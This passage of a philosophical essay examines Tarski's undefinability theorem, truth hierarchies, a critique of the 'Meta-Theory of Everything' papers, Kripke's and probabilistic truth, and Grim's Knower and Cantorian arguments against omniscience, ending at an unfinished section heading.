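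So there is no such formula. Line 3 uses the diagonal lemma, which usually concerns what a theory can prove. Here the equivalence only has to be true, and for that it is enough that arithmetic can define the substitution of a numeral into a formula. *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma* (2020) calls this version the semantic diagonal lemma and shows that it is equivalent to Tarski's theorem. To get the lemma from the theorem, suppose the lemma failed for some formula A(x), so that G ↔ A(⌜G⌝) was false for every sentence G. Then G ↔ ¬A(⌜G⌝) would be true for every G, and ¬A(x) would define truth.

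No line of the argument mentions axioms, proofs or algorithms. An algorithm computes the gap-filling operation, but that is a fact about how we code sentences, not about what anyone knows.

*Boolos-style proofs of limitative theorems* proves Tarski's theorem in another way, using names of numbers, as George Boolos did in his proof of Gödel's theorem. In a direct version of the argument, a formula names a number if it is true of that number alone. If arithmetic could define truth, it could also define "x has a name with fewer than m symbols". Only finitely many formulas are that short, so some numbers have no such name, and one of these is the least. But "x is the least number without a name of fewer than m symbols" names that number, and if m is large and written compactly, for instance as a product, this formula itself has fewer than m symbols, which is a contradiction. This argument doesn't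 use axioms or algorithms either.

A person whose answer set is true arithmetic answers every arithmetical question correctly, and Tarski's theorem does not rule this out. But the theorem implies that she cannot correctly describe her knowledge in the language she is answering in. For any arithmetical formula F(x), she would be wrong to claim that she affirms exactly the sentences whose codes satisfy F. Making her knowledge more complicated does not change this, and making it only somewhat nonrecursive is not enough to give her true arithmetic. For example, if she answered by an algorithm that could consult an oracle for the halting problem (whether a given program ever halts), an arithmetical formula would define her answer set, so the set would differ from true arithmetic.

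Some authors state the theorem in terms of proof: no consistent theory that contains Q has, in its own language, a formula True(x) for which it proves True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. A non-algorithmic kind of derivation would not overcome this limit, because the proof again needs only the diagonal lemma, which does not require listable axioms. True arithmetic, for example, has no such formula either.

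### Adding a truth predicate from outside

In Tarski's hierarchy, L0 is the language of arithmetic, and L1 is L0 with an added predicate, True0, for the truths of L0. No contradiction follows, because ¬True0(x) is not a formula of L0, so the proof stops at line 2.

*Expressive power of truth* discusses what the new predicate contributes to axiomatising theories, shortening proofs and proving reflection principles, which state that what a theory proves is true. For example, PA has infinitely many induction axioms, but the single sentence "every induction axiom is true" can replace them all. We can also add to PA the rules that truth obeys, such as that a negation is true just when the negated sentence is not, and allow induction for formulas that contain True0. We can then prove that the axioms of PA are true and that its inferences lead from truths to truths, so all its theorems are true.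 Since 0 = 1 is not true, it is not a theorem, and so PA is consistent, which PA itself cannot prove.

But L1 has sentences that L0 did not have. Applying the diagonal lemma to ¬True0(x) gives a sentence λ0 of L1 such that

λ0 ↔ ¬True0(⌜λ0⌝).

λ0 contains the new predicate, so it is not a sentence of L0, and True0 does not hold of it. It is therefore true. This is not a paradox, only a truth of L1 that True0 does not cover.

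L2 adds a predicate, True1, for the truths of L1, and True1 does hold of λ0. But L2 also contains a sentence λ1 such that λ1 ↔ ¬True1(⌜λ1⌝). By the same reasoning, λ1 is a truth of L2 that True1 does not hold of.

Taking all the finite levels together doesn't help either. Let Lω be the language with all the predicates True0, True1, True2 and so on. Each sentence of Lω contains only finitely many of these predicates, so some predicate in the series covers it. But no single formula of Lω covers all the sentences of Lω, because the proof applies to Lω too.

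We can also define arithmetical truth instead of adding it as a new primitive, if we let the language quantify over sets of numbers. Roughly, a sentence is true if it belongs to some set of sentences that classifies the sentence's parts as the rules of truth require. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) points out that such a higher-order language has further statements whose truth it cannot define.

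Each level, then, has a complete set of truths. Tarski's theorem shows that a classical language with negation and enough arithmetic to describe its own sentences contains no predicate that sorts all those sentences into true and false. The theorem does not rule out someone knowing all the truths at a given level. Grim uses hierarchies of this kind to argue against omniscience, but his argument needs further premises about what an omniscient being must know.

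A reasoner might climb the hierarchy instead of starting at the top. *Truth and AI* (2012), a blog post on artificial general intelligence, begins from the worry that Tarski's theorem leaves every such system with at least one concept it cannot represent, the meaning of its own representations. Its author had earlier concluded that this did not matter much in practice, because a system would adopt stronger languages for their faster reasoning and shorter notation. The post questions whether a system would do so. A system that plans with a simple sequence model may never learn to use an external memory it is given, because the model cannot predict how useful stored information will be later. A system can fail to move to a richer language for the same reason.

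### The Meta-Theory of Everything

Some physicists have argued that non-algorithmic understanding overcomes Tarski's theorem as well as Gödel's. In *Implications of Tarski's Undefinability Theorem on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Shabir and Khan (2024) list ten axioms for a final theory of physics, including that it is consistent and that all physics can be derived from it. They state the proof version of Tarski's theorem and conclude that such a theory cannot define its own truth. To get past this limit, they rely on the Lucas–Penrose argument that human mathematicians can see the truth of Gödel sentences that a given formal system cannot prove.

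The paper's proof of Tarski's theorem contains a slip. It substitutes the code of the formula G(x) into that same formula, which produces a sentence about a formula with a free variable, not about itself. The diagonal lemma repairs this. The appeal to Lucas and Penrose is a bigger problem. Even if mathematicians can recognise every Gödel sentence they meet, each recognition only adds a truth to what they know. Tarski's theorem is about whether a formula defines the set of truths, and knowing more of those truths does not provide such a formula.

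Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, give the fullest version of the view. They take a theory of quantum gravity to be a first-order theory, which I will abbreviate here as F: its axioms are finite in number or at least r.e., it contains arithmetic, it is consistent, and its rules of inference are the standard ones. Gödel's and Tarski's theorems then apply to F. To overcome them, the paper adds a truth predicate T from outside, together with a set of axioms about T that no algorithm can list. It calls the result a "Meta-Theory of Everything". T *certifies* a sentence φ if T(⌜φ⌝) is one of the new axioms, and a non-algorithmic rule then lets us infer φ. The axioms about T must meet four conditions:

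- S1, soundness: if T certifies φ, then φ holds in every model of F.
- S2, reflective completeness: if F proves φ, then φ → T(⌜φ⌝) is one of the new axioms.
- S3, closure: if T holds of φ → ψ and of φ, it holds of ψ.
- S4, trans-algorithmicity: the set of sentences that T certifies is not r.e.

The paper claims that T then certifies every Gödel sentence of F and can single out particular black hole microstates, and that the Meta-Theory has the "semantic closure" F lacks. It also concludes that the universe cannot be a simulation, because any simulation would be algorithmic.

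Part of this is right. Tarski himself proposed an external truth predicate as the remedy, and a predicate that holds of all true arithmetical sentences holds of every true Gödel sentence. The problems lie in the particular conditions and the claim of closure.

### The published debate

Most critics have attacked other parts of the argument. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, objects to the conclusion about simulation. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that evolves by a few fixed rules, and no algorithm can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. A computer can still run it, because computing the next state does not require settling those questions. Redden concludes that the universe would be impossible to simulate only if physical processes had to solve undecidable problems to continue.

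*The Meta-Theory of Everything and The Retreat into Mysticism* (2026) accepts the diagnosis but objects that the paper it criticizes gives no mechanism for "non-algorithmic understanding" and no way of gaining access to it. The essay favors accepting that some questions have no answer within a theory.

Two letters in the journal that published the paper are more favorable to it. *Discussion on Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* endorses the Meta-Theory but would drop its claim to completeness and keep only its claim to consistency. Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, asks for a clear statement that the understanding in question belongs to nature and not just to human minds.

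Critics of Lucas and Penrose often object that human reasoning may be inconsistent. *Reply to “Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything”* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) argues that this objection fails when the subject is nature. Its reasoning is that either a sound theory with algorithmic and non-algorithmic parts captures reality or reality is inconsistent, and that the second option is untenable.

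This leaves out a third possibility, that reality is consistent but no theory with listable axioms captures every truth about it. The natural numbers are an example. Every arithmetical sentence, including every Gödel sentence, is either true or false of them, and this does not require the structure of the numbers to contain a truth predicate.

The 2025 paper also claims empirical support. It says that an experiment would be evidence that T operates in nature if it realised a property whose truth value no recursive procedure can determine. But only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable. For example, no algorithm can decide, for every quantum system of a certain kind, whether there is a gap between its two lowest energy levels. For any one such system, though, the answer is either yes or no, so either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is correct. A single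 experiment therefore cannot exhibit a truth value that no algorithm can produce.

### What S1 allows T to certify

Redden, Khan and the reply do not discuss S1. The following objection to S1 does not appear in the published criticisms, but it is short and uses only a standard theorem.

A model of a first-order theory is a domain of objects with an interpretation of the theory's symbols that makes all its axioms true. Gödel's completeness theorem states that a first-order theory proves every sentence that is true in all its models. If a theory does not prove φ, then adding ¬φ to it causes no contradiction. The extended theory therefore has a model, because every consistent first-order theory has one. This is also a model of the original theory, and φ is false in it. The theorem is about the completeness of the rules of logic, so it is compatible with PA being an incomplete theory.

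Suppose that T certifies φ. Then φ holds in every model of F by S1, so F proves φ by the completeness theorem. T therefore certifies only theorems of F. Since F does not prove its Gödel sentence, T cannot certify that sentence. The paper's main claim about T thus contradicts its own first condition.

S1 also conflicts with S2 and S4 if we count φ as certified whenever the Meta-Theory proves T(⌜φ⌝). Suppose F proves φ. By S2, φ → T(⌜φ⌝) is an axiom, so the Meta-Theory proves T(⌜φ⌝). Every theorem of F is therefore certified, and by S1 no other sentence is. The theorems of F form an r.e. set, so the certified sentences do too, contrary to S4.

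We can avoid this contradiction, and satisfy all four conditions, by counting only the sentences T(⌜φ⌝) that are literally on the list of axioms. For example, let T certify the sentence n = n for exactly those numbers n that code programs that never halt. F proves each of these sentences, so S1 holds. No certified sentence is a conditional, so S3 adds nothing. The set is not r.e., because an algorithm that listed it would also list the programs that never halt, which no algorithm can do. We can add the axioms that S2 requires without certifying anything more in this literal sense. T then meets the paper's requirement of being nonrecursive, but it certifies only trivial sentences.

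S4 also mentions that T can certify sentences of arbitrarily high Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. F can already prove such sentences, because it proves n = n for every number n, and most long numerals are highly complex. The paper concludes that T goes beyond F by interpreting Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem to mean that F cannot decide any sentence whose complexity exceeds a certain bound. Chaitin instead proved that, above some bound, F cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity is that high.

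### Whether a weaker S1 saves the argument

The natural repair is to require only that certified sentences be true in the intended model. The paper defines the true sentences of quantum gravity as those true of the natural numbers. *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation*, a critical blog post, objects that this makes them truths about arithmetic rather than the physical world, and that the paper never derives its step from Gödel sentences to black-hole microstates. The first objection seems right for sentences about fields or curvature, which the natural numbers alone do not interpret. But we can test the repair on arithmetical sentences, where it is most likely to work.

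The paper assumes only that F is consistent, which does not rule out false theorems, so we must also assume that F proves no false arithmetical sentence. Now let T certify every true arithmetical sentence. The weakened S1 and the other three conditions then hold, and T certifies every arithmetical Gödel sentence of F. So this part of the paper's claim is still correct under the added assumption.

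However, knowing that T satisfies the repaired conditions is not enough to tell whether it certifies all arithmetical truths. T could certify only the sentences that follow from F's arithmetical theorems together with all true Π1 sentences. The set of these sentences is sound, closed under modus ponens (the rule in S3) and not r.e., and it contains F's Gödel sentence, which is a true Π1 sentence. But an arithmetical formula defines the set, so the set omits some true arithmetical sentence.

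Even if we stipulate that it does, the Meta-Theory still has a Gödel sentence. Its language contains T, so we can write a formula that defines its axioms, namely the axioms of F, the sentences T(⌜φ⌝) where T holds of φ, and the axioms for S2 and S3. From this we get a formula for provability in the Meta-Theory, including its non-algorithmic rule. We can then apply the argument that showed every sound, arithmetically definable extension of Q to be incomplete, using the richer language in place of L0. It follows that if the Meta-Theory is sound, its Gödel sentence is true and the Meta-Theory does not prove it.

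A defender could go further and take every true sentence of the enlarged language as an axiom, which would make the Meta-Theory complete for that language. But by Tarski's theorem no formula of the language would define its truths, which are now the axioms, so the theory could not state its own consistency in the usual way. This is a problem for the paper, which seeks a theory that is "self-justifying" as well as complete. Tarski called languages that have a predicate for their own truths "semantically closed", and he argued that they are inconsistent if they obey classical logic.

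The repaired Meta-Theory is thus one step up Tarski's hierarchy. The construction is legitimate, but anyone willing to stipulate a truth predicate can take the same step, and a further step can always be taken after it.

### Kripke's partial truth

Line 5 of Tarski's proof assumes that λ is either true or false. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), the philosopher Saul Kripke dropped this assumption, which allowed him to construct a language that contains its own truth predicate. He added to L0 a predicate T that can be applied to any sentence of the enlarged language. T may be true of some sentences, false of others and undefined for the rest.

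Kripke used the logician Stephen Kleene's rules for combining undefined sentences. The negation of an undefined sentence is undefined. "A or B" is true if either part is true, even if the other is undefined, and false only if both are false. "For all x, A(x)" is true if every instance is true, false if some instance is false, and otherwise undefined.

The interpretation of T grows in stages. At the start, T is undefined for every sentence. The sentences of L0 do not contain T, so they have their usual truth values. At the next stage, T is true of the sentences that were true and false of those that were false, so T(⌜0 = 0⌝) becomes true. One stage later, T is also true of T(⌜0 = 0⌝), and the process continues through the finite stages and the infinite ordinals. Under Kleene's rules, filling a gap never changes an existing truth value, so each stage keeps the values from earlier stages. Since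 there are only countably many sentences, the process reaches a stage where nothing changes. At this *fixed point*, for every sentence A, A and T(⌜A⌝) are both true, both false, or both undefined.

The liar sentence λ, which is equivalent to ¬T(⌜λ⌝), is undefined at the fixed point. It can become true at some stage only if T is already false of it, which requires that λ was false earlier. Since it can likewise become false only if it was true earlier, there is no first stage at which it could become either.

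A knower could affirm exactly the sentences that are true at this fixed point. She would know all of true arithmetic, and also which arithmetical sentences are true, which sentences about their truth are true, and so on, all in one language. The set of sentences she knows would be highly nonrecursive. It is as complicated as the set of codes of ω-proofs, and therefore more complicated than true arithmetic.

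The knower must give up classical logic. "λ or not λ" is undefined, and so is T(⌜λ⌝) ↔ λ, one of the equivalences Tarski wanted a truth predicate to satisfy. She also cannot report the status of λ. Since λ is undefined, it is not true. But in her language "λ is not true" is ¬T(⌜λ⌝), which is also undefined, so she cannot affirm it. *Tarski's truth sentences and MIRI's AI*, an online discussion, reports the same complaint about Kleene's logic, that asking which sentences are undefined gives an undefined answer.

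We cannot add to the language a predicate N that is true of every sentence that is false or undefined, and false of every true sentence. If we could, there would be a sentence ν equivalent to N(⌜ν⌝), where ⌜ν⌝ is the code of ν, and so equivalent to the claim that ν is not true. If ν were true, N would be false of it, so ν would be false. If ν were false or undefined, N would be true of it, so ν would be true. N therefore has to belong to a metalanguage, which brings back Tarski's hierarchy, as Kripke acknowledged.

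### Probabilistic truth

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proposed another way to avoid the limit in Tarski's theorem in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. They keep classical logic but replace truth values with probabilities. A function μ assigns a probability to every sentence of a language. It gives probability 1 to the theorems of some base theory and obeys the usual laws of probability, such as μ(A) = μ(A and B) + μ(A and not B). The language has its own symbol P for μ, so it can contain sentences about the values of μ.

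Ideally, μ would be certain about its own values: if μ(A) is r, then the sentence P(⌜A⌝) = r would have probability 1. The diagonal lemma rules this out. Let H be a sentence such that

H ↔ P(⌜H⌝) < 1.

If μ(H) were 1, then P(⌜H⌝) = 1 would have probability 1, so H would have probability 0. If μ(H) were below 1, then P(⌜H⌝) < 1 would have probability 1, and so would H.

The 2013 paper therefore asks for slightly less. For every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b,

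if a < μ(A) < b, then μ(a < P(⌜A⌝) < b) = 1.

This is the *reflection principle*. It gives μ access to its own values to any precision short of exact. The paper proves that some μ satisfies the principle, without constructing one, by using a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Kakutani's theorem states conditions under which a map that sends each point to a set of points must send some point to a set containing that point.

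Under this principle, μ(H) still cannot be below 1, so it is 1. The sentence P(⌜H⌝) < 1 is equivalent to H, so it also has probability 1, even though μ(H) is not below 1. But for every n, the sentence P(⌜H⌝) > 1 − 1/n also has probability 1, so the error in P is smaller than every positive fraction.

No algorithm computes such a μ if the base theory contains Q. If one did, we could go through all sentences in order, each time accepting the sentence or its negation, whichever keeps at least a third of the remaining probability. At each finite stage, the accepted sentences would together have positive probability and so be consistent with the base theory. The result would be a computable, complete and consistent extension of Q, which is impossible by Rosser's theorem. Probabilistic truth is therefore another example of something nonrecursive that still can't describe itself without restrictions.

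If the base theory includes the ordinary facts about fractions, this small error makes the sentences of probability 1 ω-inconsistent. In such a theory, P(⌜H⌝) < 1 implies that P(⌜H⌝) < 1 − 1/n for some n. This existence claim has probability 1, but each of its instances has probability 0. The sentences of probability 1 therefore cannot all be true of the ordinary natural numbers, even if the purely arithmetical ones are.

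μ also gives probability 0 to an accurate description of itself that includes its reflection principle. Let R be the sentence that P obeys the laws of probability, gives the base theory's theorems probability 1 and satisfies reflection for all sentences and fractions. μ has all these properties. Now suppose that R holds and P(⌜H⌝) < 1. Some fraction b lies between P(⌜H⌝) and 1, so by reflection P gives probability 1 to "P(⌜H⌝) < b". P then gives probability 1 to H, which contradicts the assumption. So R implies that P(⌜H⌝) is not below 1. Since μ gives probability 1 to "P(⌜H⌝) < 1", it gives R probability 0.

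## Knowing everything: the Knower paradox and Grim's arguments

Someone can know all of true arithmetic without being able to define what she knows, so Tarski's theorem does not refute a claim to that knowledge. A claim to know everything is harder to defend, because it covers truths about the claimant's own knowledge. A language that expresses these truths has a predicate for what she knows, and the diagonal lemma applies to that predicate. In *A paradox regained* (1960), Kaplan and Montague used this to derive a contradiction, called the paradox of the Knower, from a puzzle about a surprise examination.

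### The derivation

Add one predicate, K, to the language of arithmetic, and let K(⌜A⌝) mean that the knower knows the sentence A. Sentences containing K have codes too, so K can apply to them. Let Q′ be the axioms of Q together with the ordinary rules of logic for the larger language. Grim (1988), in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, uses three principles, each of which holds for all sentences A and B:

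- *Factivity*: K(⌜A⌝) → A. Whatever she knows is true.
- *Known factivity*: K(⌜K(⌜A⌝) → A⌝). She knows every instance of factivity.
- *Closure*: if B is derivable from A in Q′, and she knows A, then she knows B.

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S equivalent to K(⌜¬S⌝), which Grim reads roughly as "my negation is known". The contradiction follows in seven steps.

1. Q′ proves S ↔ K(⌜¬S⌝).
2. Let E be the sentence K(⌜¬S⌝) → ¬S, which is an instance of factivity.
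3. ¬S is derivable from E in Q′. Suppose S. Then K(⌜¬S⌝) by line 1, and so ¬S by E. Since S implies its own negation, S is false.
4. She knows E, by known factivity.
5. She therefore knows ¬S, by line 3 and closure. That is, K(⌜¬S⌝).
6. So S is true, by line 1.
7. But E is true, by factivity, and so ¬S is true, by line 3. This contradicts line 6.

No line depends on how she came by her knowledge or whether an algorithm could list it. Line 3 involves a derivation that a machine could check, but that derivation is in Q′ and does not describe her reasoning. The extension of K could be a set that is not r.e., or one that no arithmetical formula defines. Nonrecursive knowledge therefore does not escape the paradox.

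The derivation also doesn't assume she knows much. If she knew every truth of the language with K, then K(⌜A⌝) ↔ A would be true for every sentence A, which Tarski's theorem already rules out. The Knower paradox needs only one half of this equivalence, K(⌜A⌝) → A, plus the other two principles. It rules out even a reasoner who knows only some elementary arithmetic, the reliability of her own knowledge, and what follows from these.

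The derivation does need a knowledge predicate that applies to sentences containing that same predicate. E contains K, and line 4 applies K to E. Without that step, complete knowledge of arithmetic is consistent. Suppose that someone knows all of true arithmetic and whatever follows from it by logic in the language with K, but nothing else. Factivity and closure hold for her. Known factivity fails, since if she knew E, the derivation would yield a contradiction. She also doesn't know ¬S, because if she did, S would be true and she would know a falsehood. By line 1, S is therefore false and ¬S is true. So she misses at least two truths, E and ¬S, but both are about her own knowledge, and she still knows every truth of arithmetic.

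### Giving up one of the principles

Any two of the three principles are consistent. The arithmetician just described satisfies factivity and closure. If K held of every sentence, known factivity and closure would hold trivially, though K would no longer stand for knowledge. Someone who knew all the instances of factivity and nothing else would satisfy factivity and known factivity but not closure.

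For humans, closure is the obvious principle to drop, since nobody knows all the consequences of what they know. The logician Jaakko Hintikka, whose epistemic logic contains a similar principle, defended it as an idealisation that describes people who follow up every consequence. Grim replies that the paradox makes the ideal incoherent. If no possible knower satisfies the three principles, our failure to satisfy them is not just a human limitation.

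Someone who claims to know everything can't drop any of the Knower paradox's three assumptions about knowledge. If factivity fails, she accepts a falsehood. If factivity holds but she doesn't know some instance of it, there is a truth she doesn't know. And if she knows A but not some B that is derivable from A in Q′, then she doesn't know B even though it is true, because Q's axioms are true.

Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, presents a version that replaces known factivity, the second principle, with the assumption that the knower knows one simple tautology. This assumption looks much weaker, but together with the third principle, closure, it still implies known factivity. Closure in this version covers derivations in the whole system, which has factivity among its axioms. Every instance of factivity is therefore derivable from the tautology, and closure implies that the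 knower knows it.

### Propositions and operators

A defender might say that people know propositions, not sentences, so K was the wrong kind of predicate. Grim, building on work by C. Anthony Anderson, answers by redefining K(⌜A⌝) to mean that A expresses some proposition she knows. K is then again a predicate of sentences, the three principles are as plausible as before, and the derivation works unchanged. Grim points out that this does not require every proposition to have a sentence that expresses it, only that E expresses a proposition and that she knows it. The defender can still deny that a language can describe what all its own sentences express, but this means accepting a hierarchy of expression relations.

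Another reply is that knowledge is an operator, not a predicate. A predicate attaches to the name or code of a sentence, while an operator attaches to the sentence itself, as "not" does. Montague drew the same conclusion about necessity. The reply avoids the contradiction, as a proof that Grim credits to Evan Conyers shows. Let □A mean "she knows that A", and delete □ wherever it occurs. □A → A becomes A → A, and the other principles become equally harmless, so a contradiction in the system with □ would give one in the system without it. Deleting □ amounts to reading "she knows that A" as "A", which is how the operator would behave if she knew everything.

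The reply works because ordinary operators can express so little. A is always a proper part of □A, so no sentence of this form can be about itself. We can even add variables for propositions and claim omniscience, "for every p, if p then □p", without contradiction. The contradiction returns if the language can also name its own sentences and connect those names with the propositions the sentences express. Grim regards banning such devices as a desperate measure, since anyone can name an expression by putting quotation marks around it. A being who knew everything would presumably also know which sentence expresses which proposition.

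Grim concludes that the paradox depends on the expressive power of the system, not on whether knowledge is expressed by a predicate or an operator. To show this, he built a system called Q+, in which the code of a formula is itself a sentence, the formula's "counter-formula". He proved that Q+ is consistent if Q is. The diagonal lemma holds in Q+ for operators, and adding an operator that obeys the knowledge principles for coded sentences produces the Knower paradox. In the same system, an operator that applies directly to a formula, and not to its counter-formula, can obey similar principles without contradiction. Conversely, des Rivières and Levesque had shown in 1986 that a predicate avoids the paradox if its range is restricted to that of an ordinary operator.

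### A hierarchy of knowledge predicates

We can also follow Tarski's hierarchy and replace K with a series of predicates K0, K1, K2 and so on, where each applies only to sentences whose knowledge predicates come earlier in the series. The instances of factivity for K0 contain K0, so only K1 and later predicates apply to them, and the derivation stops at line 4. Someone can still know a good deal about her own knowledge. For example, she can know all of true arithmetic in the sense of K0 and also know, in the sense of K1, that this knowledge is complete and free of error.

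But "she knows all truths" can't be stated in the hierarchy, because any predicate we use to state it leaves out truths containing that predicate. Suppose the claim means that for every truth there is some level at which she knows it. "Known at some level" is then a new predicate, and we can form a sentence equivalent to "she does not know this sentence at any level". If she knew it at some level, it would be true, and so she would not know it. She therefore doesn't know it at any level, so the sentence is true and she doesn't know it. Adding another level doesn't help, just as it didn't with Tarski's truth predicates. Grim concludes that hierarchies avoid the paradox by giving up the notion of omniscience.

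The philosopher Tyler Burge tried to keep global claims within a hierarchy. In his account, the level of "true" depends on the context, as the reference of "here" does. "Every sentence is true or not" becomes a schema with an open index i, which is filled in on each occasion of use. Grim objects that if the schema applies to itself, it breaks the rule that keeps the hierarchy consistent, and if it doesn't, it is not about all truths. A believer in omniscience could accept the second alternative and affirm "she knows the truths of level i" for each level in turn. This is coherent but weaker than a single claim that she knows every truth.

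### The Divine Liar

Grim, in *Problems with Omniscience*, gives a shorter argument. Let X be anyone who might be omniscient, and consider the sentence

(D) X does not believe that D is true.

D states that X doesn't believe D. If D is true, X fails to believe a truth. If D is false, X believes a falsehood. X is not omniscient in either case. Grim calls this argument the Divine Liar. It assumes only that D is true or false, and doesn't need closure or known factivity. Saying that D is neither true nor false does not help X much, because if X believes only truths, X then doesn't believe D, which is what D states.

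The truth that X misses need not be mysterious, since anyone other than X can believe D consistently. A hierarchy of belief predicates blocks the argument by excluding D, but it has the same drawback as before.

Grim also argues that some truths are available to only one person. In John Perry's example, a shopper follows a trail of spilled sugar around a supermarket until he realises that the torn sack is in his own cart. He then knows something he would express as "I am making a mess". According to Grim, nobody else can know this, because knowing that a certain man is making a mess is not the same thing. Perry himself thinks the shopper comes to believe a proposition in a new way rather than learning a new one. If Perry is right, an omniscient being could know the same proposition without thinking of it in the first person. Grim answers that the shopper plainly learns something.

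### The Cantorian argument

Grim's best-known argument concerns the number of truths. Suppose there is a set T of all truths, and let t be one of them. For each subset of T, either it is true that t belongs to it or it is true that t does not. Different subsets give different truths of this kind, so there are at least as many truths as subsets of T.

But every set has more subsets than members, as Georg Cantor proved. Suppose we could pair each member x of T with a subset f(x) so that no subset is left out. Let C be the set of all x in T that do not belong to f(x). Then C is f(c) for some c, and c belongs to C exactly when it doesn't, which is impossible. So every such pairing leaves out some subset, and there are more truths than T has members. Grim concludes that there is no set of all truths, and therefore nothing for an omniscient being's knowledge to consist of.

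Grim also reports that J. H. Sobel extended the argument to knowers who are not omniscient. Suppose someone knows, of each set containing only propositions she knows, that she knows every member. She would then know a different proposition for each subset of her knowledge, and so would know more propositions than she knows. On this argument, nobody can know that much about her own knowledge, however little she knows about anything else.

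In *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments*, an exchange between Plantinga and Grim (1993), the philosopher of religion Alvin Plantinga accepts that there is no set of all truths but asks why omniscience needs one. A being is omniscient if, for every proposition, it knows whether that proposition is true. Plantinga argues that "every proposition is true or not true" makes sense whether or not the propositions form a set. Grim first answers that the only available semantics for "every" uses a set as its domain. Plantinga replies that this semantics cannot explain "every", because it already uses the word to refer to every member of the domain. This reply seems right. Set theorists routinely make claims about all sets, although standard set theory has no set of all sets.

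Richard Cartwright and Keith Simmons have also tried to do without a set. As Grim describes their proposals, they treat the truths as a "many" that need not form a "one". Gary Mar proposed using W. V. Quine's set theory New Foundations, in which Cantor's theorem does not hold in the form the argument needs. Grim objects that New Foundations has technical defects, including a failure to provide for mathematical induction in general. His main answer to all these proposals is that the argument does not need sets or classes.

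This plural version compares the truths that some being knows with the truths about one or more of them. A relation maps the known truths *into* these further truths if it pairs each known truth with exactly one of them and never pairs two known truths with the same one. It maps them *onto* the further truths if it also leaves none of them out. Grim claims that the known truths can be mapped into the further truths but not onto them, and his argument follows Cantor's proof. Given any such pairing, consider the known truths whose partners are not about them. There is surely a truth about exactly these, for instance that they are all true. No known truth can be paired with this further truth, because the further truth would then be about that known truth exactly when it was not. (If there are no such known truths, a small extra step gives the same result.) So there are always more truths than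 the being knows.

This answers the critics who objected only to sets. But it still depends on the premise that whenever we pick out some truths, there is a further truth about exactly those, and Plantinga rejects this kind of premise. He considers the case where we pair each proposition with itself. The argument then requires a proposition about exactly those propositions that are not about themselves. We would naturally state it as "For every proposition p, if p is not about itself, then ...", but Plantinga thinks such a proposition is about all propositions, not just those that satisfy the condition.

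Grim replies that if the troublesome item is not a proposition, it is still a condition or specification, and since there is a separate truth about each condition, we can run the argument again with conditions. He also asks for a rule that tells us which diagonal propositions to reject, and doubts that there can be one. Plantinga offers no such rule. He would give up whichever premise has the least intuitive support, and he finds "every proposition is true or not true" far more certain than the diagonal premises.

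Plantinga also argues that Grim's position undermines itself, because the conclusion that no proposition is about all propositions is itself about all propositions. Lembke (2012) agrees and calls the argument self-referentially incoherent. In response, Grim prefers to assert no conclusion and only show believers in omniscience that their own assumptions conflict. Plantinga answers that the premises are also about all propositions, so if they imply that there are no such propositions, they cannot all be true.

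This last point limits what Grim can assert, but the conflict remains. Someone who claims to know every truth still has to reject one of the premises, and the best candidate is the one Plantinga rejects. She must then hold that there are some truths with no further truth about exactly them. This resembles the restriction in standard set theory that not every condition determines a set. Plantinga admits that his solution has a drawback, since the diagonal propositions do seem to exist. The Cantorian argument therefore doesn't refute omniscience, but it shows what a defender must give up.

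Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, denies that "truth" and "proposition" are legitimate sortals, terms for kinds of things we can distinguish and count. If he is right, the absence of a set of truths is no evidence against omniscience. Grim and Nicholas Rescher have explored collections called plena, in which each sub-collection corresponds to a different member. Plena require a logic that gives up the law of excluded middle, the law of contradiction, or both, and Grim thinks saving omniscience does not justify this.

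### All truths, or all truths of a subject

Grim's arguments are directed at someone who claims to know every truth, and not all of them apply to someone who claims to know only the truths of a stated subject. The Cantorian argument does not apply to arithmetic. Arithmetical sentences are finite strings of symbols, so the true ones form a countable set. That set has uncountably many subsets, and there is a truth about what each subset contains, but these are not truths of first-order arithmetic.

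According to Grim, there is no set of all truths of a given kind if truths about the membership of sets of such truths are also of that kind. This condition may hold for metamathematics. He suggests it would hold for mathematics as a whole if every conjunction of mathematical truths, however long, were itself a mathematical truth. It fails for the true sentences of any single language whose sentences are finite strings from a countable alphabet, because there are only countably many such sentences. The Cantorian argument therefore does not rule out a person whose answer set contains every true sentence of such a language, even if the language has a predicate for her knowledge.

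The Knower paradox and the Divine Liar, by contrast, do apply to a single language if it can express what the claimant affirms. If she affirms exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, then by Tarski's theorem arithmetic can't express what she affirms, and no sentence of arithmetic states that she does not affirm that very sentence. Neither paradox therefore refutes her claim to complete knowledge of arithmetic. The argument from the spilled sugar doesn't apply either, because arithmetic has no word for "I".

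A claim to know all the truths of physics is more vulnerable. Suppose the claimant is a physical device, and the language of physics contains arithmetic and can express whether the device would affirm the sentence with a given code. By the diagonal lemma, some sentence of physics is then equivalent to the statement that the device would not affirm it. If the device would affirm the sentence, the sentence is false. If it would not, the sentence is a truth of physics that the device misses. This holds whether or not an algorithm could reproduce the device's answers. The device could know every physical truth that is not about its own answers, but a claim to know all of physics would have to make that exception.

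## Knowledge that is not held in sentences

The argument against a device that claims to know all of physics treats the device's knowledge as the set of sentences it would affirm. Someone who regards complete knowledge as nonlinguistic can object that Gödel's and Tarski's theorems are about sets of sentences, so they don't apply to a skill, acquaintance with a friend or a state of direct awareness.

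Both premises are true, but a theorem can limit things that it isn't about. Theorems about triangles, for example, limit how a builder can cut the timbers of a triangular roof frame. Whether nonlinguistic knowledge escapes the limits found by Tarski and Gödel depends on how it is connected with sentences, and its defenders describe that connection differently.

### Direct awareness

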